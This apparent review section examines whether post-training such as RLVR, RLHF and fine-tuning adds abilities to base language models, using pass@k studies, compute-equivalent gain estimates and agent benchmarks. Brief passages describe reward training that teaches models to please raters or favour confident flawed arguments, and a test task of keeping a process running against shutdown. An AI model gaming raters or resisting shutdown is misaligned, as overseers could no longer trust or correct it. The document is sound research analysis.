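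In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the sampler on newer models and harder problems. On the same mathematics test, it beat ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature by 2–4 points, while RLVR beat it by about 13. On AIME problems the sampler gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Newer versions might do better. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) saves computing power by concentrating the rewriting where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) uses a similar idea and reports better reasoning than the original sampler.

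The sampler also uses much more compute than ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that it generates $NT/(4B)$ times as many tokens for an answer of $T$ tokens, with blocks of $B$ tokens and $N$ rewrites per block. Their average answer had 679 tokens, which gives a factor of 8.84. The factor is proportional to the answer's length, so at the same settings it would be about 88 for an answer ten times as long.

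### An ability at an ordinary price

Karan and Du estimate that sampling a set of problems this way takes roughly as much compute as one pass of RLVR training over the same number of problems. However, a developer only has to train the model once, and it then gives the better answers without the extra sampling. The sampler has to run on every request, so a service that answers a million questions a day would have to generate as much text as it normally would for 8.84 million.

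Prompting takes much less compute. A developer can write a prompt like URIAL's once, store the model's processing of it, and add it to every request without users noticing. Prompting is therefore a realistic substitute for much of what preference tuning does for the tone and layout of a chatbot built on a strong base model. It is less convincing as a way to prevent rare bad answers. LIMA responded safely to only 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and Zhou and colleagues warn that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak response, which a company with millions of users will encounter every day.

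If the base model needs many attempts to get an answer right, a user who can't check the answers may not be able to benefit from the ability, however much they spend. Training that makes the right answer come first makes a model nobody would pay for usable, even if it adds no knowledge. Customers and investors respond to that change, so it could speed up deployment as much as a new ability would. However, the best evidence of this change in facts and reasoning comes from training that rewards correct answers. The comparable evidence for preference tuning is mostly about style, helpfulness and safety.

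## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers go past the base model?

RLVR uses much the same optimisation as RLHF, but its reward is harder to exploit, so developers can train against it for longer before it becomes misleading. This makes RLVR a good test of how far reinforcement learning can improve a language model when the reward is reliable. If RLVR can't teach new abilities, RLHF probably can't either, and even if RLVR can, RLHF might do so only where the reward model scores answers accurately enough.

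### The crossing curves

Much of the debate began with Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their mathematics experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had already trained RLVR versions of these base models, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave each model between 128 and 1,024 attempts at problems from six tests, ranging from school mathematics to AIME.

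The RLVR models did better with only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the largest base model led by about nine points after 128 attempts. Two RLVR models known for strong AIME results started almost 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind too. The starting models also overtook their RLVR versions on programming and image questions, although these starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

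Most of these RLVR models learned through GRPO, short for "group relative policy optimization". For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

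Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The percentages solved were:

| GRPO training | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
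| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the first-attempt gain came in the first 150 training steps, which barely narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The next 300 steps raised the first-attempt score on Omni-MATH by about three points but lowered the score with 256 attempts by more than four. RLVR doesn't always narrow a model's range, since in a comparison of six algorithms, all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 with 256 attempts. But none came close to matching, on the first attempt, the base model's score with 256 attempts, and on Omni-MATH that gap stayed above 40 points.

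Averages can hide new abilities, so Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. That one problem is weak evidence of a new ability, because the starting model might have solved it in another batch of samples.

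Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model would have written the RLVR model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

The RLVR model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was already in the base model. But they tested only two problems, and their measure of predictability, perplexity, averages over every token. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that has a one-in-a-million probability under the base model, that step raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never take it.

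The base model still overtook the RLVR model after several changes to training or sampling. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did raising the RLVR model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. A small KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

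Distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and that model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. This fits Li and Liu's view that supervised training can add abilities when the examples come from a better source. It doesn't show that imitation is better in general, because the distilled model learned from a much stronger teacher, itself trained with RLVR, while the RLVR models learned only from their own attempts and the scores those attempts received.

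### Longer training and stricter marking

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let RLVR permanently overtake the base model. The developers of ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) argued in 2025 that it could. They trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported solving some problems that the base model had not solved even with extensive sampling. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* reports that ProRL's developers suspected earlier runs had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. The developers also acknowledged losses in pass@k, and ProRL ended up behind its base model on the leg_counting puzzles. Longer training alone is unlikely to be enough, since Yue and colleagues' model solved fewer problems the longer they trained it.

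Another RLVR model, AceReason-Nemotron, is a clearer counterexample. Its developers reported that it improved pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts and kept its lead on a recent set of programming problems, where lucky guesses are very unlikely.

In mathematics, some of the base model's successes after many attempts may be guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* compares Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR version, using an AI judge to check the reasoning as well as the answer. When only the answer counted, the base model caught up as usual. When the reasoning also had to be right, the RLVR model kept its lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 through 1,024 attempts. The lead was especially large on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was smaller on two easier tests, and RLVR brought no improvement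 on Minerva.

The same study explains why a reward for answers might improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $a$, and flawed reasoning with probability $b$. The average reward is then $\mu = pa + (1-p)b$, and GRPO's expected advantages in a large group are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p\,(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

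With $p = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the expected advantage is 1.46 for an attempt with sound reasoning and −0.36 for a flawed one. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the reasoning itself is never checked. In practice, this was slow. After 180 steps, the model in the study answered most of the easy training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

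The derivation explains why sound reasoning becomes more common, but the base model could have been capable of it all along. The claim that RLVR extends the model's range depends on the trained model's lead at 1,024 attempts, and that lead depends on the judge's verdicts. The researchers took several verdicts on each solution and checked some by hand, but such judges can still miss faulty steps. Yue and colleagues' small hand checks also found mostly valid reasoning behind the base model's rare successes.

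### Teaching at the edge of what a model can do

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails, because all the rewards are zero and so are the advantages. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of eight attempts has only a 3% chance of containing a success, so the model learns little from the hard problems that would extend its abilities most.

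Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this by teaching the model a little before each of three rounds of RLVR. In each round, they gave the model 256 attempts per problem to find out what it could solve. They chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to them. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

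Across five models and three mathematics tests, this curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed 538 problems. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before. Chance explains some of the gains and losses. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will miss it in a batch of 256 about 60% of the time and may well solve it in the next batch. The net gain of 188 problems is therefore a better measure than the 226 newly solved.

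Some of that improvement may come from better presentation of answers. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B got only 17.7% of MATH500 right on its first attempt, about half of what Yue and colleagues measured. Another starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, was the reasoning model used to judge AIME solutions in the study above, yet here it solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. Scores this low suggest that the models often failed to finish or to give an answer the checker could read. The method also depends on a teacher, so its gains come from both reinforcement learning and imitation.

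### Rewards handed out at random

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were right, and its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), so random rewards produced almost three quarters as large a gain. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

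One explanation for the gains from random rewards is that the training algorithm reinforces what the model already tends to do. GRPO, like PPO, clips its updates, usually at about 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token at 1% therefore hits a ceiling at 1.2%, while a token at 90% would have a ceiling of 108%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the ceiling limits increases only for rare tokens, so common behaviours become more common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already often reasoned in code, which seems to have helped it with mathematics. Other researchers calculate that this clipping effect is too small to matter.

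Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems during training. When given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

The training prompts also matter. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gain with 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, the same Qwen model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. For a version of OLMo 3 that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, even the narrow set of prompts was harmful, and random rewards cut its score on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. Random rewards seem to sharpen a model's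 existing habits on the prompts it sees, which helps only if those habits are good. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) therefore uses random-reward training to test for dormant ability.

A large gain over the base model may therefore mostly show how badly the base model was used. Researchers can guard against this by running a random-reward control, testing several model families and using problems newer than the model. Contamination can also inflate the base model's score in Yue and colleagues' comparison, since a model that has partly memorized a solution may produce it at least once in 256 attempts. Many of the experiments on both sides rely on Qwen models.

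### Combining skills the model already has

Nobody can be sure what was in an ordinary base model's training data. Some researchers avoid this problem by teaching a model separate skills and then testing whether reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. In a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model first learned individual functions such as $f$ and $g$, but saw no examples of $f(g(x))$. According to Qu, reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine the functions, and the model could use this skill in new settings.

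*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a different result for a similar test. The model learned to solve algebra problems of one or two steps and was then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. It improved substantially on these chains if its earlier supervised training had included some chains of two problems. Otherwise it didn't improve at all, although it knew every separate skill. Yuan and colleagues' model may have had an advantage because it was large and its pretraining had probably included other kinds of composition.

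*OMEGA* (2025) describes models that, after reinforcement learning, often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. On problems that called for a different strategy from the one they had practised, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Training on combined problems works better than training on single ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that the answer to one supplied a number needed in the other, and then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original single problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also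 improves the separate skills. It recommends training AI agents on whole workflows, because the harder part of using tools is deciding what to do next with each result.

Longer chains might only repeat the same kinds of steps, so *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined how models built their solutions. The task was Countdown, where the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 28 as $(2+5)\times(7-3)$. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and produce expressions with structures they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions like the one above first and still struggled with some lopsided ones, where each operation after the first uses the result of the one before.

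### A model whose whole training is known

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch so that they knew everything it had seen. They invented an alphabet of 20 symbols and rules for replacing a symbol with a string of others, or replacing the string with the original symbol. They pretrained the model on long chains of these replacements, with one rule applied at each step. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a given string to a single symbol. It earned a reward if it wrote its steps in the right format and ended with the right symbol, even if some of the steps broke the rules.

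The model could write only 256 tokens per attempt. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". The researchers knew all the rules, so they could tell valid shortcuts from invented ones.

The two hardest levels had 16 test problems each, and the pretrained model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts per problem. That is nearly 33,000 failed attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved some of these problems within 16 attempts, even though its training had included only the three easier levels. At first it got better at applying single rules. Valid shortcuts became common after about 5,000 training steps and more common than single-rule steps at around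 12,500, and the model increasingly reused shortcuts it had found earlier.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which imitates only the model's own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. GRPO filtered them better because it also learns from failures. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and that a certain step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that contain the step gives a total proportional to

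$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of four successes and nine of twelve failures, the difference in frequency is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$, and GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the successes, so the model learns to reproduce the shortcut.

Shortcuts also depended on pretraining. They became common only when pretraining had included many reductions in a row. A model that had seen as many reductions, but scattered among other steps, rarely developed shortcuts.

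The researchers then had Qwen3-4B do a similar task, simplifying logical circuits. Supervised training first taught it to remove one gate at a time. The test had 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, the model also correctly used a type of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

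This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the starting model almost never uses. But the problems were so hard because of the token limit. The models already knew the individual steps and might have solved more of the problems with room to write out every step. They learned a faster way to use rules they already knew and did not discover any new ones.

### Changing the starting point

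Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by changing how likely a model was to give a certain answer before reinforcement learning began. In one task, the model had to produce a film quotation. With training, Qwen2-7B went from giving it 3.5% of the time to 99.9%, and Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 tries, did not learn to produce it.

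They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. One reward was for the right final answer only. The other also gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate steps, which a language model checked. To create a version of the model with almost no chance of success, they first trained it to avoid the correct answer. It solved the problem this often:

| Training | Ordinary model | Model trained to avoid the answer |
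|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer | 10.2% | 0% |
| Reward for intermediate steps too | 92.2% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. The table supports the narrower conclusion that rewarding intermediate steps made an existing ability reliable, since a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. In the one case where the ability was out of reach, the model learned some of the intermediate steps but never gave the right answer. The researchers also built the reward from the solution to the problem they tested, which developers can't do for unsolved problems.

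Qu's framework helps make sense of these results by rating a model on two scales for each task. The first is how often the model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and the second is how well it performs the separate skills when someone else combines them.

If a model does well on both scales, reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what it can already do, as in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests. If it has the skills but rarely produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them. Qu puts Yuan and colleagues' experiment in this category, and the rewriting task also fits. If the model also lacks the skills, it needs more pretraining or supervised examples before reinforcement learning can do much. A model that solves the task but seems to lack the skills is probably using another method or a memorised answer, or else the researchers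 have broken the task into the wrong skills.

The framework makes predictions that researchers can check before they train anything. Its weak point is the list of skills. Researchers choose the skills themselves in an artificial task, but a proof or a piece of software can be broken down into skills in many ways. A model may also fail a test of a skill that it uses well in context.

### When reinforcement learning adds abilities

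Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can add an ability when the model already has most of the parts, the training tasks require it to combine them, and some attempts succeed or at least earn partial credit. Easier problems, as in the rewriting task, or a few worked examples can provide those early successes. Without early successes, more training on a pass-or-fail reward achieves little. Training before RLVR may also matter. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models improved their scores over many attempts as well as on the first, while supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mostly made the answers less varied.

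Yue and colleagues tested only models that write one answer and receive one verdict. They suggest that agents, which act, see what happens and try again, might gather experience that the base model could not have produced by itself. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message gains information that was not in its prompt, so repeated sampling from a base model without tools would not be a fair test of what the agent has learned.

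RLHF meets some of these conditions. Its reward models give graded scores, its raters can compare whole answers that combine many skills, and it usually starts from a model that has learned from worked examples.

The difficulty is getting a reward that is accurate enough for long training. In the rewriting task, valid shortcuts became dominant only after thousands of training steps, with a reward that was never given for a wrong final symbol. Training for that long against a fixed reward model may well make answers worse, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

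Raters' mistakes also change what the model learns. In the formulas above, training favours whatever is more common in rewarded attempts than in unrewarded ones. If raters approve of 50% of sound arguments and 60% of confident but flawed ones, $a - b$ is negative and training makes flawed arguments more common. A checker can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but such mistakes should be rarer in mathematics and code than in essays or advice.

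The critics claimed that reinforcement learning could go much further than imitation. The rewriting experiment partly supports them, because GRPO kept improving after imitation of the model's own successes had levelled off. Distillation from a stronger model is still a very effective form of imitation, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to copy. The claim is mostly untested for RLHF, since none of these experiments used human preferences as the reward. A fair test would need tasks where raters judge the answers and a hidden checker scores their correctness.

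## How much is post-training worth in agent tasks and in training compute?

A ten-point rise on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a 70% win rate among raters, so researchers have tried to express such gains in a common unit: the extra pretraining needed to produce the same improvement. They have also tested whether post-training helps models finish long tasks on their own, which matters more for risk than most exam scores.

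### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a model after pretraining, from better prompts to RLHF. Suppose a developer trains a base model with compute $C$, and some technique then raises its score on a test from $p$ to $p^*$. If a base model without the technique would have needed compute $C'$ to score $p^*$, the compute-equivalent gain is

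$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Davidson and colleagues used only published results, which they searched for cases where a small model with a given technique beat a larger one without it. Training a language model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. All the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so $D$ cancels, and the ratio of two models' training compute equals the ratio of their parameter counts.

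On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with a few solved examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without examples. The examples were therefore worth at least a 26-fold increase in training compute on SuperGLUE (about $175/6.7$). On two other tests, they were worth about a twofold increase.

Davidson and colleagues use raters' preferences to estimate the gain for InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning gave a bigger improvement over a well-prompted GPT-3 than making the model 30 times larger. RLHF then gave a bigger improvement over supervised fine-tuning than making the model 130 times larger. Multiplying the two gives a combined gain of more than 3,900-fold.

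The product of 130 and 30 is much less certain than either factor. The 130 comes from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model that did better than a 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Multiplying by 30 assumes that this SFT model would beat an untuned GPT-3 with more than 5 trillion parameters, which nobody has trained. Replacing 30 with 4, as a footnote to the estimate does, gives 520. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combined techniques usually bring much less than the product of their separate gains. They call the InstructGPT figure overly optimistic because reinforcement learning had trained the model to please raters.

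InstructGPT's estimated gain was more than a factor of 130 on TruthfulQA and two summarization tests, but there was little or no gain on most other standard tests. Depending on the test, the same tuning was worth anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of thousands.

### Why the large factors mislead

A large gain can mean that the technique is powerful or that extra pretraining does little for that test. The second may be true of TruthfulQA, since a larger model also learns more of the misconceptions it covers. Researchers also tend to publish results from tests on which their method does well, which raises the estimates. In some comparisons, the larger model had trained on too little text for its size, so a better-trained one would have needed less compute to match the technique.

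The estimates become more fragile when no larger model is good enough to match the improved one. Davidson and colleagues then sometimes assume that a score rises by a fixed number of points each time compute grows by a given factor. If multiplying compute by $r$ adds $\Delta_r$ points and the technique adds $\Delta$ points, then

$$\mathrm{CEG} = r^{\,\Delta/\Delta_r}.$$

Davidson and colleagues apply this method to LATS, a program that lets a language model explore several courses of action. On a set of questions that require combining facts, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler program. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which they take to be a tenfold increase in training compute, had added 15 points. At that rate, LATS's gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. The factor would be 89 if GPT-4 had added 20 points, and about 7,900 if it had added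 10. For one combination of techniques in mathematics, the same method gives a factor of 1.2 million. They concede that some of these figures are implausibly high.

The measure also leaves out what post-training costs. If post-training uses a fraction $f$ of the compute spent on pretraining, the developer has spent $(1+f)C$ in total, so the net gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{CEG}}{1+f}.$$

For InstructGPT, $f$ was only 0.018 by OpenAI's figures, so the correction hardly matters. If a developer spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the correction would halve the gain.

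Despite these problems, Davidson and colleagues think the estimates are informative when taken together. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5 on some test, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of pretraining. But the measure doesn't work for tasks that no base model can do at any size, since no value of $C'$ would be large enough. They give AI agents as an example, because a language model can't run code or browse the web without a program that connects it to those tools. For agents, counting the tasks a model completes before and after post-training is more useful.

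### GPT-4 as an agent

In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published such a comparison for GPT-4. It used 195 tasks in 12 groups. Some were practical, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, or keeping a process running while another program tried to shut it down. Reasoning problems, such as answering questions and making estimates, made up about 60% of the weight.

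METR connected each model to the same simple program, which let it run commands and Python code. The base version of GPT-4, which was also given an example of how an agent behaves, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's tuned version of June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR puts the improvement at 26 percentage points before rounding. METR's most elaborate agent improved by about as much when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

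METR then tried to improve the tuned model's results further by switching to OpenAI's chat format, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions. At each step, GPT-4 proposed eight actions and the reward model picked one. With all these changes, the success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The result suggests that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has tuned a model competently, but METR tried only a limited set of techniques and still expects considerable room for improvement.

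The 26-point gap reflects everything OpenAI did to GPT-4 between the end of pretraining and June 2023. METR had no copies of the model from before and after RLHF, so it could not separate the effects of RLHF from those of supervised fine-tuning or other training. The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the gap, because for some groups of tasks, METR first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the group only if the agent succeeded at least once.

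Even so, OpenAI's tuning was worth about as much as a new generation of model on METR's tasks, and far less on exams. When OpenAI compared GPT-4's base and RLHF versions, their average exam scores were almost the same, so by that measure the tuning was worth little or no extra pretraining.

### Giving base models a fairer test

METR spent only a day or two prompting the base model, and acknowledges that more work would probably have narrowed the gap. Later studies show how much such work can matter. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software projects. It reports that untuned models solve almost none of the problems, even with many attempts, because they can't reliably write commands in the format that standard agent programs require.

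Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, adapted the agent program to the base models. They presented each task as a log for the model to continue and supplied the first three steps from a tuned model's attempt. They checked that these steps didn't give away the solution. A model that repeated itself, or submitted an answer before changing any code, got one hint. The results for two models, in percent, were:

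| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, tuned | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Solved within eight attempts | 56.2 | not reported | 59.4 | not reported |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted an answer | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

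The base models could already do much of the work, but they often failed to recover from a mistake or to finish. Post-training roughly doubled how often they revised their code after a failed test. With eight attempts, Qwen's base model solved more problems than its tuned version did with one, but MiMo's base model still solved far fewer than its tuned version did on the first attempt.

On a sample of 100 problems, Qwen's base model solved 4% when it had to write everything in JSON, a rigid data format, but 33% with the layout Qin and colleagues preferred. Part of what METR measured in GPT-4 may therefore have been the base model's trouble with the format.

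The measured gaps between base and tuned models are rough. Qin and colleagues tested the tuned models with an ordinary agent program and no opening steps, and they call the comparison descriptive. Yu and colleagues tested the tuned Qwen model under different conditions and report a score of 69.2%, 20 points higher than Qin and colleagues measured. That difference is larger than the whole gap Qin and colleagues found between the base and tuned versions.

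Base models have also changed since GPT-4. Qin and colleagues tracked a 30-billion-parameter model of their own through five stages of pretraining. Its first-attempt score rose from 10.2% to 27.3% in the third stage, when they added records of agents at work and lengthened the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Tuned models often produce such records. When they do, the new base model benefits from earlier post-training, so comparing it with its own tuned version understates what post-training has contributed.

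Qin and colleagues changed the data and the text length together, so they can't tell which caused the jump. Anyone who credits reinforcement learning with AI's recent progress faces the same problem. Developers have put more effort into RLVR in recent years, but they have also changed their pretraining data, model sizes and agent programs. Faster progress in the same period is consistent with a large effect of reinforcement learning, but showing that effect would require a comparison in which developers changed only the reinforcement learning.

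### How far supervised fine-tuning goes

Yu and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They gave three base models identical supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning or preference data, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified:

| Base model | After supervised fine-tuning only | Maker's own tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 53.1% | 60.5% |
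| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.2% | 69.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone therefore raised the models' scores in a standard agent program from near zero to between 73% and 88% of what the makers' versions scored. RLVR, preference tuning, better or more examples, and any differences in how the makers ran the test together account for the remaining 7 to 10 points, so preference tuning could explain only some of that gap.

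Yu and colleagues used 16.8 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, about 40 times as many as Davidson and colleagues estimate for InstructGPT's supervised stage. The examples come from an internal collection at the chip company NVIDIA. The experiment shows that a developer with such examples can build a capable agent without doing reinforcement learning itself. But if the collection includes solutions by models that someone else trained with reinforcement learning, the agent gained some of the benefit of that training by imitation.

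*No Second Run* (2026) reports a similar result for another 30-billion-parameter model. With supervised fine-tuning on 6.33 billion tokens and no reinforcement learning, the model was competitive with fully post-trained models on a hard software test and on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test. Its developers present this as a reference point rather than a like-for-like comparison, because most of the other models had much more extensive post-training.

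### AI agents that do the post-training

Post-training has itself become a task for AI agents. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. The agents had to raise the model's score by any method they liked, without training on the test's own questions. There were four base models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests. The table gives the average results, in percent, for five of the tests and the overall score:

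| Test | Base model | Base model with examples | Best agent overall | Makers' tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Short Python problems | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Overall score | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

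The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6. The overall score is a weighted average in which each test's weight is

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{tuned}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where $s_i^{\text{tuned}}$ and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ are the scores of the makers' tuned versions and the base models. With these weights, the gap between base and tuned models counts equally on every test. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of it, while examples in the prompt closed 24% with no training at all.

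Much of the early gain comes from learning to answer in the required format. The science questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but the base models scored 8.5% because they often failed to use that format. Rank and colleagues expect an agent could reach an overall score of about 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and present their answers correctly. Going further would probably take reinforcement learning, imitation of a stronger model or new methods.

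Function calling, in which a model writes an exact command for software, is the skill on this list that agents most depend on. Examples in the prompt barely helped, but a few hours of training brought the models close to their makers' own versions. The AI agents doing the training relied almost entirely on supervised fine-tuning, though Claude models sometimes added RLVR. Rank and colleagues found only one attempt at preference tuning, and it was for creative writing, so function calling evidently did not require human preferences.

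The gap was largest in creative writing, where the makers' tuned versions scored nine times as high as the best agent's, as judged by a language model. Preference tuning may be an important part of the makers' advantage, since writing has no correct answer to check. But the makers also used far more data and compute, so the result doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed.

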